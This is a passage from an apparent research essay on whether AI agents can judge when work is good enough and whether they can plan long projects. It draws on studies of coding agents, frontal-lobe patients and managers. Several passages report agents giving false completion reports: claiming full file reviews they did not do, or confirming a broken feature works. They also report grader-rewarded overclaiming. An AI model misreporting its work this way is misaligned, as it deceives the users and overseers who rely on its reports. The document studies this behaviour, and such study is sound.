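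Judging when work is good enough is a different skill from passing tests, finding errors or knowing how likely the work is to be correct. Somebody has to choose the tests, and a report can pass them all and still be too slow to use. An agent might list all three faults without realising that managers will forgive an error of a few dollars but not the wait. Confidence is a belief about whether the work is correct, not about how correct it needs to be. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated its success rate on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. A model that predicted its success rate accurately might still spend a week on the ugly chart.

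*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) separates deciding what to do next from deciding whether the agent has done enough. The usual signals that an agent has done enough, such as a model writing "DONE" or approving its own checklist, are easy to produce and have little evidence behind them.

Agents sometimes judge work to be good enough when it isn't, and sometimes the reverse. The first mistake occurred in a real session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), in which a developer asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error, because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

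Polishing for too long is harder to notice. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) recorded the code after every command while open models fixed bugs from SWE-bench Verified. After its own tests first passed, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs in one scaffold. In 80 to 87% of the runs, it then submitted the same code it had when the tests first passed.

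Whether the extra work was wasted depends on what a fix is worth. An agent's own tests are only a rough guide to whether a bug is fixed, since the hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where the agent's had passed. The researchers tried a rule that stops a run once the same code has passed twice. Over 386 new runs, it cut costs by 22.8% and lowered the share of solved bugs by one percentage point, though they couldn't rule out a drop of more than two points. Using the central estimates, stopping early is worthwhile if a solved bug is worth less than about 23 times the cost of a run. If a run costs $1, the agent should stop for a user who values a fix at $10 and carry on for one who values it at $100, but it can't tell from the code which user it has.

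More work can also make the result worse. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its code after the tests had passed twice, it broke working fixes more often than it repaired faulty ones. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) studied loops in which one model drafts an answer and another criticises it. Choosing the best draft in hindsight gave better answers than any practical stopping rule, so later drafts were not reliably better.

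### Code that passes its tests

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the tests those developers had written, and its solutions passed them 38% of the time (±19 points).

METR then manually reviewed one solution to each of 15 tasks. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none could be merged into the project without substantial further work.

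| Defect | Solutions that passed the tests | Solutions that failed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 1 of 4 | 11 of 11 |
| Too few tests of its own | 4 of 4 | 10 of 11 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 3 of 4 | 8 of 9 |
| Formatting and similar faults | 3 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Other problems of code quality | 2 of 4 | 7 of 11 |

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a solution fit to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Even 26 minutes is about a third of the time the original developers took for the whole task. The estimates are rough, and the developers did not make them.

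One task was to write a function that cuts a piece of text at given positions without splitting an emoji in half. The agent's version did the same thing as the human-written one, but it was longer, didn't use a helper function the project already had, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR thought fixing these problems would take 15 minutes.

An agent might submit code like this because it can't do better or because it wrongly judges that the work is finished. METR scored the code but not the agent's opinion of it, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. Inability seems unlikely in the emoji case, since a model that can write a small function can easily document it.

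### What maintainers would merge

In METR (2026), four maintainers of three software projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI solutions to 95 issues. Most of the solutions had passed the benchmark's tests. They came from five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each solution. The maintainers either accepted each one or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

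METR mixed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged in with the AI solutions. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written ones, so a single rejection is weak evidence that a solution is bad. To correct for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. The models' merge scores were still 24 percentage points below their test scores on average. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI solutions that pass the tests.

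Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. Others were more serious because the solution broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, and the tests had missed these failures.

Time horizons depend heavily on how the work is judged. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon on this benchmark was about 50 minutes based on the tests, but about eight minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. GPT-5's fell from 39 minutes to two. METR is confident that the tests overstate horizons by a lot, but less sure of the exact values, because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

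If it stayed constant, a gap of that size would delay a forecast but not overturn it. Going from eight minutes to 50 takes about 2.6 doublings, or 18 months at the long-run rate of one every 207 days. A widening gap would make the delay grow. METR found that merge scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but called this weak evidence. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it can't be distinguished from zero.

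METR does not claim that the agents lack the ability to satisfy maintainers, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI warns that this may happen when tests are written for one specific change, although METR found it for only one of the 27 issues it checked.

The tasks were small, and the human solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average. If agents fall short of a maintainer's standard on work this size, then short tasks do require judgement about what is good enough, and the exercise claim is false for this skill. Automatic scoring just doesn't measure that judgement. This also gives forecasters a reason to worry, since an agent can have an excellent record on short tasks without anyone having checked its judgement.

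### Unfinished work that agents report as finished

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues sorted 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 by what went wrong. In 16, the agent stopped partway and submitted an answer that was nonsensical or that it hadn't checked. Only eight of 31 failures by an older GPT-4 model fit this description. The comparison is loose because o1 failed on harder tasks. Both models are also now old.

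Newer models still leave work unfinished, and they often hide it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to check a billing service for security problems. Every collection fitted within the models' context windows, and a file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened.

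Skipping files can be a sensible use of effort if the agent admits it, but agents admitted it in only 19.6% of the incomplete reviews. In 52.8% they claimed to have read everything, and in the rest they didn't mention the skipped files. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user in either way ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Agents that skipped files but claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the collections, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

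Poor judgement may not be why agents reported incomplete reviews as complete. Each agent's context showed which files it had opened, so it may have been able to tell that its review was incomplete and still reported otherwise. Claude Fable 5 opened every file in 47% of its runs, compared with 25% for the weaker Claude Sonnet 5. But within each of the two model families tested for this, stronger models were no more likely to disclose that a review was incomplete. The general-competence view explains the first result better than the second.

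The size of the job also seems to matter. The researchers used large collections partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. An agent can easily finish a small job and truthfully say so. As the job becomes more tedious, finishing it takes more effort, but claiming to have finished is as easy as before. Short tests would therefore rarely reveal this kind of weakness, even though the longer work requires no new ability.

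A false report does more damage in a long project than in a short task because later sessions rely on the record of earlier work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that one wrong claim can mislead the agent in later steps or mislead another agent.

### Training and instructions

A missing ability would explain these failures, but so would the way developers train agents and the instructions that users give them.

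Agents may simply have learned to satisfy tests and graders. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Perhaps what models learned from impossible tasks didn't transfer to tedious ones. Smyth and colleagues suspect that rewards for apparent completion cause the behaviour, but their experiment didn't test this.

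If that explanation is right, the separate-skills view is partly correct, since agents got better at passing tests without also gaining good judgement. But the skills would differ by whether a test can score the work, rather than by how long the work takes. Developers could then train agents on short tasks scored by a reviewer instead of a test. METR's 2025 study suggests that language models might do the reviewing if their judgements are good enough. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting solutions also changed from model to model. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, so whatever Anthropic changed between them helped with more than passing tests.

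Yang and colleagues showed that short tasks can teach a model at least a habit of stopping. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on 215 examples of stopping and 896 of continuing, all from its own bug-fixing runs. Over six training repeats, the model cut costs on new tasks by 30% and solved about one percentage point fewer of them. But it had learned to imitate the rule of stopping after two passes, which it could follow without considering what the fix was for.

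Another possibility is that nobody told the agents what the reviewer wanted. The instructions in METR's 2025 study were to test the solution, run any formatting checks the project had, and look over the final changes. They did not mention documentation, so its absence may be only weak evidence of poor judgement. Formatting faults are harder to excuse, because three of the four solutions that passed the tests had these or similar faults despite the instruction to run the checks.

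METR thought in 2026 that better prompting would probably resolve many of the problems with code quality. GPT-5.5 wrote tidier code when told to avoid bloat, though Greenblatt's agents needed reminding. But a lack of style instructions can't explain why some solutions failed to fix the bug. An agent with good judgement would also work out some of the standard for itself. Both projects in the 2025 study were full of documented code, and the agent had instructions to search the project for context if anything was unclear.

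### Asking for a verdict

Agents might also be able to judge their work well but only do so when asked. Yang and colleagues tested this by asking Qwen3.6-27B whether to submit when its own tests first passed. It answered yes in only 6 to 7% of 439 cases. In 61 to 72% of the cases where it carried on, its code already passed the hidden tests. A fresh copy of the model acting as judge did better and saved 14.0% of the cost, but the simple rule of stopping after two passes saved 20.8% on the same runs.

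Other agents are too easily satisfied. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated the chance that completed work was correct. A Gemini model was the most overconfident, predicting a 77% success rate when the real rate was 22%. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs tended to produce the most accurate estimates, but they were still too high. So agents don't reliably judge work well when simply asked whether it is correct, though asking them to find faults helps.

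Agents that needed help did much better when they had a way to ask for it. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put obstacles into repair tasks so that an agent could not finish without outside help. They tested eight models over 19,371 runs. In nearly every run that needed help, the agent found enough evidence to show it, usually within a few steps. Even so, 34.0% of these runs continued until the budget ran out. Adding a tool for requesting help cut that share to 6.7%. For models that ignored the tool, the researchers added an external monitor, which nearly tripled the success rate once they had removed the obstacle.

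Most of these agents could apparently recognise that they were stuck, and lacked only a prompt or a means to say so. This suggests that they weren't missing an ability, at least for this decision. But an agent that is stuck can point to evidence, such as a failed command, that mediocre work often doesn't produce.

Engineers at Anthropic dealt with mediocre work by pairing an agent that builds an application with another that evaluates it. According to OE Global's *Anthropic details multi-agent harness for long-running applications*, agents consistently overrated their own mediocre work, while a separate evaluator tuned to be sceptical gave useful feedback. Feedback helps only if the builder acts on it, and in the shadow evaluations of AI research, agents mostly responded to serious criticism by narrowing their claims.

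Before the evaluator could grade designs well, Anthropic's engineers also had to write criteria that turned subjective questions about design into ones it could answer. For the sales report, the criteria would have to state that a 40-second wait matters more than an error of a few dollars, and a person who knows to write that has already made the hardest part of the judgement.

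## Whether leading projects is a distinct skill in people

Researchers have studied people who organise work badly for much longer than they have studied agents. If someone can do every part of a job well but can't run it, then being skilled at the parts doesn't guarantee being able to organise them, at least in people.

### Patients who could do each task but not all of them

*Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) reports the clearest dissociation, in three patients with head injuries that damaged the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on other tests of frontal-lobe function. But all three had severe difficulty with two tests that required them to do several fairly simple, open-ended tasks over 15 to 30 minutes.

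In the first, the six elements test, a person gets the materials for six tasks. *The Behavioral and Cognitive Executive Disorders of Stroke* describes a later version with two rounds each of naming pictures, doing arithmetic and taking dictation. The person has to attempt all six tasks while obeying a rule about switching between them. There isn't enough time to finish everything, and nobody says when to move on. The score depends on how many tasks the person attempts within the rules, so someone who does sums perfectly for the whole session scores badly.

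The multiple errands test takes place in a real shopping area. Each errand is easy, but fitting them all in without supervision is difficult.

The three patients typically spent too long on individual tasks. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients formed an intention, such as switching to the dictation after a few minutes, but could not bring it back to mind later unless something in front of them prompted it.

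Other studies fit this account. According to *Personally salient, emotionally negative task contexts provoke goal neglect in depression*, patients with frontal damage could say they were supposed to switch between the six tasks, but were less likely than other people to do it. In another study, in *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration*, patients with damage to the left frontal lobe had no particular trouble working out how to approach a modified version of the test, but did badly because they broke its rules.

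So the patients could make a plan but didn't act on it at the right moment. If Shallice and Burgess's explanation is right, an alarm every few minutes might have helped them a lot. One of the agents in the shadow evaluations of AI research also didn't keep to its own plan, though it made the opposite mistake and moved on too soon.

This is good evidence that people can do single tasks well and still fail to organise several. It is much weaker evidence about long projects, because the tests last half an hour at most. The tests were hard because they lacked prompts, so if organising is a separate ability, a short task can still exercise it, provided the task has several parts and leaves the person to decide when to switch between them.

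### Whether the patients had lost intelligence

The patients' normal intelligence scores may have been misleading. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems such as completing a pattern of shapes, from crystallised intelligence, which includes knowledge such as vocabulary. Many intelligence tests measure both, so a patient who has lost some fluid intelligence can still get a normal score by knowing a lot of words.

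*Binet's Error* credits this argument to the neuroscientist John Duncan, who used it to explain why damage to the frontal lobes often leaves IQ unchanged. He thinks the frontal lobes set up goals, keep them in order and check progress towards them, and that these functions make up much of fluid intelligence. If he is right, the patients may have lost some of a general ability that single tasks also use, and organising six tasks may just need more of it. That would favour the general-competence view, or the intermediate possibility that long work needs more of a shared skill.

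To test this, researchers compare patients with healthy people who have the same fluid intelligence. If the patients still do worse on a test, they must have lost something else as well. Roca, Manes and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, report that in their earlier studies fluid intelligence entirely explained the deficits of frontal patients on some classic tests. The main comparison, from 2010, also included tests on which a deficit remained:

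| Test | What the person does | Did a deficit remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Card sorting | Works out a sorting rule and notices when it changes | No |
| Verbal fluency | Lists as many words as possible, such as words beginning with F | No |
| Trail Making B | Joins numbers and letters in alternating order | No |
| Hotel Task | Divides 15 minutes between five jobs in a hotel | Yes |
| Proverbs | Explains what proverbs mean | Yes |
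| Faux pas | Notices when someone in a story says something tactless | Yes |

The Hotel Task closely resembles the six elements test. The person can't finish all five jobs and has to divide their time evenly among them, about three minutes each. It therefore matters that the deficit on this task remained after accounting for fluid intelligence. The remaining deficits also seemed to go with damage to the right anterior frontal cortex, whereas the deficits that fluid intelligence explained did not depend on where in the frontal lobe the damage was.

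This partly answers Duncan's argument, and it comes from a group that includes Duncan. Fluid intelligence accounts for much of what frontal patients lose, but apparently not for all of their trouble dividing time between tasks. However, the second set of tests is an odd mixture that includes understanding proverbs and noticing tactless remarks. These have little to do with running a project, so what the patients lost may not be specifically a skill of organising.

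Measurement error could also leave a false deficit. A short test measures fluid intelligence imperfectly, so two people with the same score may differ in the ability itself. But the same correction removed the deficit in card sorting, so error alone would explain the Hotel Task result only if that task depended on fluid intelligence much more heavily than card sorting does.

Later findings make even the first half of the table less certain. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, patients with frontal damage still did worse at verbal fluency after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* calls the role of fluid intelligence in these deficits controversial, because one research group found no link between frontal damage and lower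 scores on a test of reasoning about patterns.

### Salespeople who become managers

Healthy people don't show such sharp contrasts, but companies create a natural experiment whenever they promote someone for being good at a different job. The Peter Principle, a half-serious idea from a 1969 book, holds that companies promote people until they reach a job they can't do. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) looked for this pattern at 131 firms among sales workers, whose individual performance is easy to measure. The data covered 38,843 workers, of whom 1,553 (4%) became managers, according to Fin24's *Why the wrong people often get promoted* (2019).

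Workers who sold more were more likely to become managers, but among those promoted, the better sellers tended to be worse managers. Benson and colleagues conclude that firms give too much weight to current performance and too little to other visible characteristics that better predict how well someone will manage. Firms may do this because the hope of promotion might motivate other workers to sell more.

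Among promoted workers, skill at selling can be negatively related to skill at managing even if being good at selling makes someone a better manager. A negative relation in this group therefore doesn't show that the two skills are unrelated or opposed. Suppose a company has 400 salespeople, 100 in each of the four groups below. Strong selling adds one point to a person's quality as a manager, and strong coaching adds three. The company promotes anyone who is strong at either.

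| Selling | Coaching | Quality as a manager | Promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 8 | Yes |
| Strong | Average | 5 | Yes |
| Average | Strong | 7 | Yes |
| Average | Average | 4 | No |

Across all 400 people, strong sellers would make better managers, with a mean score of 6.5 against 5.5 for average sellers. Among the 300 the company promotes, the mean is still 6.5 for strong sellers but 7 for average sellers. The company promotes average sellers only if they can coach, but it promotes some strong sellers for their sales alone. Anyone who studied only the managers would wrongly conclude that selling ability makes people worse at managing.

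It is less clear how much of the real result comes from selection. In *The Economics of the Peter Principle*, Kling quotes an earlier abstract in which Benson and colleagues said higher earlier sales predicted worse management even after they accounted for selection. The claim in the published abstract is weaker. A later team of economists, citing the 2019 paper, thinks making managers better at the underlying work probably improves their management.

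The study therefore shows that sales figures are a poor way to choose managers, which is some evidence that managing takes a separate ability. It doesn't show that this ability has to do with the length of the work. A salesperson who becomes a manager takes on different tasks, but not necessarily longer ones, since closing a single large deal might have taken her months.

### Managers assigned at random

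An experiment can avoid the problem of selection by choosing managers at random. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with 555 people at a laboratory in England, reported in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* They chose managers by lottery in half the sessions and gave the role to the people who wanted it most in the other half. Each manager then led four different two-worker teams for about 15 minutes each.

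The teams solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and a team's score was its lowest score among the three kinds, so answering 20 numerical problems didn't help if nobody had worked on the spatial ones. The manager decided who worked on what, could change this at any time, and solved problems as well. Only the manager could see the team's score, but the manager's screen didn't show which kind of problem had the lowest score. Each worker could see the score for the kind they were working on, so the manager had to keep asking them to find out which was lowest.

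Everyone had taken individual tests on the same three kinds of problem beforehand. This allowed the researchers to separate skill at the problems from skill at managing, using a simple model:

G = a·M + b·W + e

G is the team's score, and M and W are the manager's and workers' scores on the individual tests. a and b show how much M and W matter, and e is the part of G that the individual scores don't predict. One team may do better than predicted just because its members got on well, but if all four of a manager's teams do, the manager is probably the reason.

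Managers made a consistent difference. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's score by 0.22 standard deviations, after adjusting for everyone's skill at the problems. Without that adjustment the figure was 0.28, about the same as the benefit of workers one standard deviation better at the problems. Comparing the squares of 0.22 and 0.28 suggests that roughly 60% of the variation in managers' contributions was unrelated to their measured skill at the problems.

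That supports the view that managing is a partly separate ability, but the estimate is imprecise. The main result was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The same estimate for managers chosen by lottery alone was 0.18 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). A manager's own skill at the problems also helped the team about as much as management skill did, though some of that benefit came from the problems the manager solved personally.

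The researchers then looked for what predicted good management. Among managers chosen by lottery, contribution had a correlation of 0.22 with fluid intelligence and 0.23 with economic decision-making. The test of economic decision-making was the Assignment Game, in which a player allocates workers to tasks and has to notice who is relatively better at what. Each correlation explains only about 5% of the variation. Skill at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes did not predict managers' contribution in this group, and neither did age, sex or work experience. Teams whose managers had wanted the job did slightly worse than teams with managers chosen by lottery.

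All the measured characteristics together explained 20% of the variation. The remaining 80% includes noise that no characteristic could predict, because four short sessions give a rough estimate of how good a manager is, so it doesn't measure an unknown talent for management.

### From the laboratory to shops and careers

Weidmann and colleagues also studied store managers at a large South American retailer that moved some managers between its grocery stores. The researchers used 28 months of records to estimate each manager's effect on sales. As in the laboratory, economic decision-making skill was the best predictor of performance. Managers who scored one standard deviation higher on it had, on average, an effect on sales that was 0.19 standard deviations higher. Fluid intelligence had no clear relationship with performance this time.

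According to the paper, skills, age, sex and experience explained about 24% of the differences between store managers. That figure looks too high, because an analysis that included only the fluid intelligence score, which predicted almost nothing, still explained 14.5%. Much of the 24% probably comes from adjustments for which group of stores a manager worked in.

The paper estimates that a manager one standard deviation above average raises a store's sales by 25%, or $4.1 million a year. This estimate deserves some caution because headquarters chose which manager went to which store, rather than assigning them at random. The researchers also identified the better managers from the same sales records they used to measure the rise in sales, which would tend to exaggerate it.

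The researchers found the careers of 73 of the laboratory managers on LinkedIn. People who had managed one standard deviation better in the laboratory had 0.16 more promotions a year, compared with an average of 0.25. If that holds up in a larger sample, how well someone manages strangers for an hour is related to how well they do over years of work. But companies promote people for the wrong reasons, as the sales study found, so a promotion isn't proof of good management.

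The Assignment Game, a short exercise in dividing resources, provides the best evidence from people for the general-competence side. It predicted performance both in the laboratory and in jobs that last for years, so a brief game seems able to measure at least part of the ability to divide effort. But the correlations are low enough that abilities the game doesn't measure could explain much of the variation in performance.

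### Leading a team of AI agents

Someone who leads software agents doesn't have to win their trust or cheer them up. If leading agents and leading people required quite different abilities, that would suggest that motivating people is central to leadership. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) compared the two by having 249 people each lead six teams of three human followers and six teams of three followers running on GPT-4o.

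The teams solved puzzles in which no member had enough information to find the answer alone. In one, a team had to identify a rare fish and the virus making it ill. Each member had eight clues per puzzle, four of which nobody else had seen, and some were irrelevant. One clue might rule out the yellowfish because the sick fish had no yellow spots, while another described where greenfish go to find food. Followers could talk only to the leader, who questioned them in a text chat and then gave a probability for each of five possible answers.

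Good leaders did far better than bad ones. Those one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for those one standard deviation below. A leader one standard deviation better than average improved the team's result by about 0.65 standard deviations, with either kind of follower. After the researchers allowed for typing speed, fluid intelligence and skill at solving similar puzzles alone, the effect was still around 0.55. (NBER's *Leadership Skills*, a summary of the study, gives slightly lower figures of 0.52 with AI followers and 0.46 with people.)

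These effects are two to three times as large as those in the experiment with three kinds of problem, probably largely because of the design. In this experiment, the leader controlled all communication and gave the final answer alone, so a bad leader could waste everything the followers knew.

People who led AI agents well also tended to lead people well. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for measurement error. Among leaders with equal puzzle skill, typing speed and fluid intelligence, the corrected correlation was still 0.69. Good leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions, and their conversations had more back-and-forth. The number of words they wrote made no difference.

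Emotion seemed to matter less with AI followers. Leaders who expressed more positive feelings got better results from people but not from GPT-4o. The ability to recognise emotions correlated at 0.45 with success at leading people and 0.37 with success at leading agents, a difference small enough to be chance. The second correlation is a little higher than one might expect. Recognising emotions may go along with a more general ability to work out what someone else knows, which would help with either kind of follower.

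In this experiment, then, good leaders largely found out who knew what and combined that knowledge, and they did this equally well when they didn't have to motivate anyone. An orchestrator that directs subagents needs the same ability. However, both tests used the same kind of puzzle, so the high correlation could partly reflect skill at these puzzles that the individual tests missed.

### How far the human evidence applies to agents

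Leading people involves more than running a project. In the experiment with randomly assigned managers, good managers monitored which kind of problem was falling behind, gave people suitable work and kept them motivated. Giving people suitable work mattered least of the three. A programmer who spends a month on her own project has to notice what is falling behind, but she has no team to motivate. If good managers stand out partly because they motivate people well, studies of management will make running a project look more distinct from other work than it is.

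The experiments also leave out most of what Newman found hard about large projects. Every team had a fixed goal and a score, so no manager had to decide what the work should include or discover weeks later that the goal was wrong. The store managers worked for years, but headquarters set the strategy. These studies therefore provide almost no evidence either way about scoping work or revising goals.

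Findings from the patients may not apply to AI models, for a different reason. An injury can take away one ability and spare another because the two depend, at least partly, on different areas of the brain. A trained model need not have the same divisions. It might use the same internal machinery to fix a bug and to plan a week's work, or it might separate abilities that always go together in people. For the same reason, a work trial can predict a person's later performance better than it predicts an agent's.

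Dissociations that researchers find in agents are more relevant than those found in patients. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 makes relatively good time forecasts but keeps time poorly, which nobody would have predicted from studies of patients.

Even a perfect dissociation in people would not settle whether practice on short tasks transfers to long projects. The three patients had presumably learned to organise their days long before they were injured, and they may have learned it from ordinary errands that took a few minutes each. Their injuries show that people can lose this ability while keeping others, but not how they acquired it. A forecaster who wants to know whether agents will learn to run projects by practising short tasks would learn more from an experiment on people who have never run one. Half of them would do short tasks for a year, and then everyone would run a project.

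## Systems that split planning from execution

In some systems, one agent plans and others carry out the plan, so a researcher can swap the planner, keep the workers and see how much the result changes. This comes close to replacing a manager's planning ability while leaving everything else about her team unchanged, which nobody can do with a human team.

### One round of planning and work

Suppose a company wants its online shop to accept three more currencies. The orchestrator divides the work among subagents and writes an assignment for each. One will change how the shop displays prices, another will change the checkout, and a third will change refunds. Each subagent works in its own context window, which contains its assignment and whatever it looks up, but not the orchestrator's reasoning or the other subagents' work. When a subagent finishes, it returns a result, which may be only a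 summary.

The orchestrator compares the results with the goal. If the refunds subagent reports that old orders don't include an exchange rate, the orchestrator has to change the plan. It might have the checkout subagent save the rate with every new order, then start another round. It repeats this until it judges that the shop is ready.

In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator can't act on the outside world and has only two tools, one for delegating and one for finishing. When it delegates, it chooses the subagent's instructions, background information, tools and model. The orchestrator therefore makes most of the decisions that supposedly distinguish projects from short tasks, while the subagents do the short tasks.

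### Replacing the planner or the workers

Here are some invented success rates for the currency project:

| | Weak subagents | Strong subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Weak orchestrator | 20% | 30% |
| Strong orchestrator | 50% | 65% |

A stronger orchestrator adds 30 or 35 percentage points, while stronger subagents add only 10 or 15. Planning is the main bottleneck here, but this doesn't show that it is a separate skill, because a model that plans better is probably also better at fixing failing tests. It would be more useful to compare two orchestrators with equal scores on short tasks. If the same subagents got very different results under each, the short tasks must not measure something that matters for projects.

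The result of a run also doesn't show whether a fault was in how the planner divided the work or in how it had the agents collaborate. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes this as a problem for training with a single reward at the end. Its planner therefore makes the two decisions in separate stages, so that training can compare several ways of collaborating on the same division of the work.

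### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that answers questions by searching the web and a company's own documents. A lead agent makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, in case the window fills up. It usually starts three to five subagents, which search in parallel and report what they find. The lead agent then decides whether to start more subagents or write the answer.

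On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided the search among the subagents and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

Much of this gain may have come from doing more work rather than from planning. Anthropic measures work in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Compared with a chat, a single agent used about four times as many tokens and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent system probably used nearly four times as many as the single agent. On a public test of finding obscure facts online, token count alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

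People also supplied some of the judgement needed to divide the work. Early lead agents started as many as 50 subagents for a simple question. They also gave vague assignments, such as researching the semiconductor shortage. One subagent investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's research on supply chains in 2025. Because agents struggled to judge how much effort a question deserved, engineers wrote rules into the lead agent's instructions. A simple fact should take one agent and three to ten tool calls, a comparison should take two to four subagents, and complex research should take more than ten.

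### Cursor's planners and workers

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran hundreds of agents on one program. In the first design, all agents had equal status. Each claimed a task in a shared file and locked the file while updating it. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three.

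Replacing the locks with a simpler system exposed a different problem. With nobody in charge, agents avoided difficult tasks, made small, safe changes, and worked for long periods without progress. Carlini's agents also built their C compiler with nobody in charge, but they had his tests to guide them.

Cursor then separated the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could appoint other planners for particular areas. Each worker finished one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. The agents spent nearly a week writing a web browser. In another project, they spent over three weeks converting Cursor's own code from one software framework to another. The converted code passed the early automatic checks but still needed careful review.

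GPT-5.2 was a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for coding. This is close to the kind of evidence that would support the separate-skills view, because it suggests that training for coding doesn't necessarily produce the better planner. But Lin gives no scores for either model, and GPT-5.2 is newer and may have been the better programmer. Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

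The change of design seems to have helped a lot, but nobody ran the two designs on the same project with the same models and budget. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor credited both smarter models and the software that coordinated them. If the models were the same in both designs, they could already take on hard problems but did so only when instructed to take responsibility for them. The engineers had to discover that the agents needed this instruction. According to Lin, getting the prompts right took extensive experimentation and mattered more than the models or the rest of the scaffold.

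### Why divided agents make conflicting decisions

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had argued against systems like these. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines an orchestrator that has to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. It assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first mistakenly builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. A third agent then has to combine them.

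Giving both subagents the full request would prevent some of these mistakes, but the bird and the background could still have different visual styles. Every action involves small decisions that nobody wrote down, and neither subagent can see the other's. If the two parts depend on ten such decisions and the subagents agree on each one 95% of the time, they will agree on all ten only about 60% of the time. Yan therefore recommended a single agent that works through everything in order, with another model to summarise the history if it gets too long.

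He also expected agents to get better at sharing context with each other "for free" as they got better at communicating with people. The general-competence view would predict this, but his follow-up ten months later, *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026), suggests that it was only partly right. The paper reports that models have become much better at summarising what a collaborator needs to know, and that a manager copy of Devin can divide a large task between other copies. But managers that had learned from delegating small pieces of work gave overly detailed instructions, which backfired when the managers didn't know the code well. They also assumed that other agents knew things nobody had told them. Subagents didn't pass on discoveries that mattered to the rest of the team, because their training had never required it.

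This is some of the more direct evidence for the transfer claim, since practice at small delegations left managers with habits that hurt larger ones. But the account comes from one company, Cognition, and includes no measurements. Cognition also says it has made progress on each problem through dedicated work and expects the next models to start closing the gaps.

The designs that worked best for Cognition let only one agent write code, while others advised it. A reviewing agent found an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposed, and about 58% of the bugs were severe. The reviewer worked best when it knew nothing about how Devin had written the code. Yan attributes this partly to the reviewer's short context, because models make worse decisions as their context grows. A second agent can therefore improve the result by starting with a short context, even if it has no ability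 that the first agent lacks.

### When dividing the work helps

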